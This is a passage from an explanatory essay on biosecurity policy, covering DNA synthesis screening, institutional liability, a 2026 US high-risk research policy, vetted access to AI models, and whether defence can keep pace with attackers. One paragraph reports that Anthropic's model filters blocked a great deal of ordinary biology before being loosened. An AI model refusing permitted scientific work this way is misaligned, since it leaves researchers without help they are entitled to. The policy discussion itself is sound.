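Screening is a fairly light burden for most customers. The open letter of June 2026 calls it one of the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available", and a routine order should pass through software without much delay. The burden is heavier for scientists who study dangerous pathogens to prevent disease, because their orders are the most likely to need review.

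The November policy adds legal risk because, as NTI notes, one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. NTI lists this among the policy's strengths, since it gives universities a strong reason to check what their staff buy. It may also make them overcautious about legitimate projects. Esvelt expects the system to create a great deal of extra work for the biosafety officers who will have to run it.

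American researchers are also subject to a July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for assessing the rest (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). A laboratory could therefore need approval for its project, a certified supplier for its DNA and vetted status to use the best AI model. Each requirement may be reasonable, but meeting all three could be hard for a small team.

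Open data has helped biologists develop treatments, and nobody can count the discoveries that limits on data and models prevent. Anthropic had to loosen its filters in August after they blocked a great deal of ordinary biology. Controls on a narrow set of orders, data and requests are easier to defend than controls on biology in general, as long as officials and companies also track how often the controls obstruct legitimate work.

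### Whether defence can keep pace

The pessimistic view is that an attacker needs to find only one gap while defenders have to close them all. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* draws this comparison with cybersecurity and discusses a 2025 RAND report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker.

The comparison is less convincing for the period before an attack. Every stage of a plan has to succeed, so defenders can prevent the attack by blocking any one of them. After a release, the attacker has the advantage because the pathogen spreads by itself, while doctors have to notice it, governments have to slow it, and companies have to test a vaccine and manufacture it for millions of people. These steps take months and a great deal of money even when they go well.

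Governments have also moved slowly. Biden's order on AI dates from October 2023, but the United States will not have verified screening in full force until October 2027, and then only for people with federal funding. Developers had already raised their risk ratings for biology in 2025. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told the Hindustan Times that preventive infrastructure should be built now because nobody knows exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance.

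In reply, supporters of biodefence can point out that many of its layers, such as hospital sequencing, masks, clean air and vaccine factories, would also help against a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident. Gronvall uses this argument to call for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness. Such spending would be worthwhile even if language models added nothing to the risk, so governments don't have to settle the dispute over uplift before they act.

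Model safeguards, vetted access and attribution are of little use against a natural outbreak, and synthesis screening is of no use, so how much to spend on these measures depends on how likely an attack is. An engineered pathogen might defeat vaccines and drugs that governments had stockpiled for natural ones. Respirators and air filters are much less vulnerable because they remove particles from the air regardless of what the particles contain.
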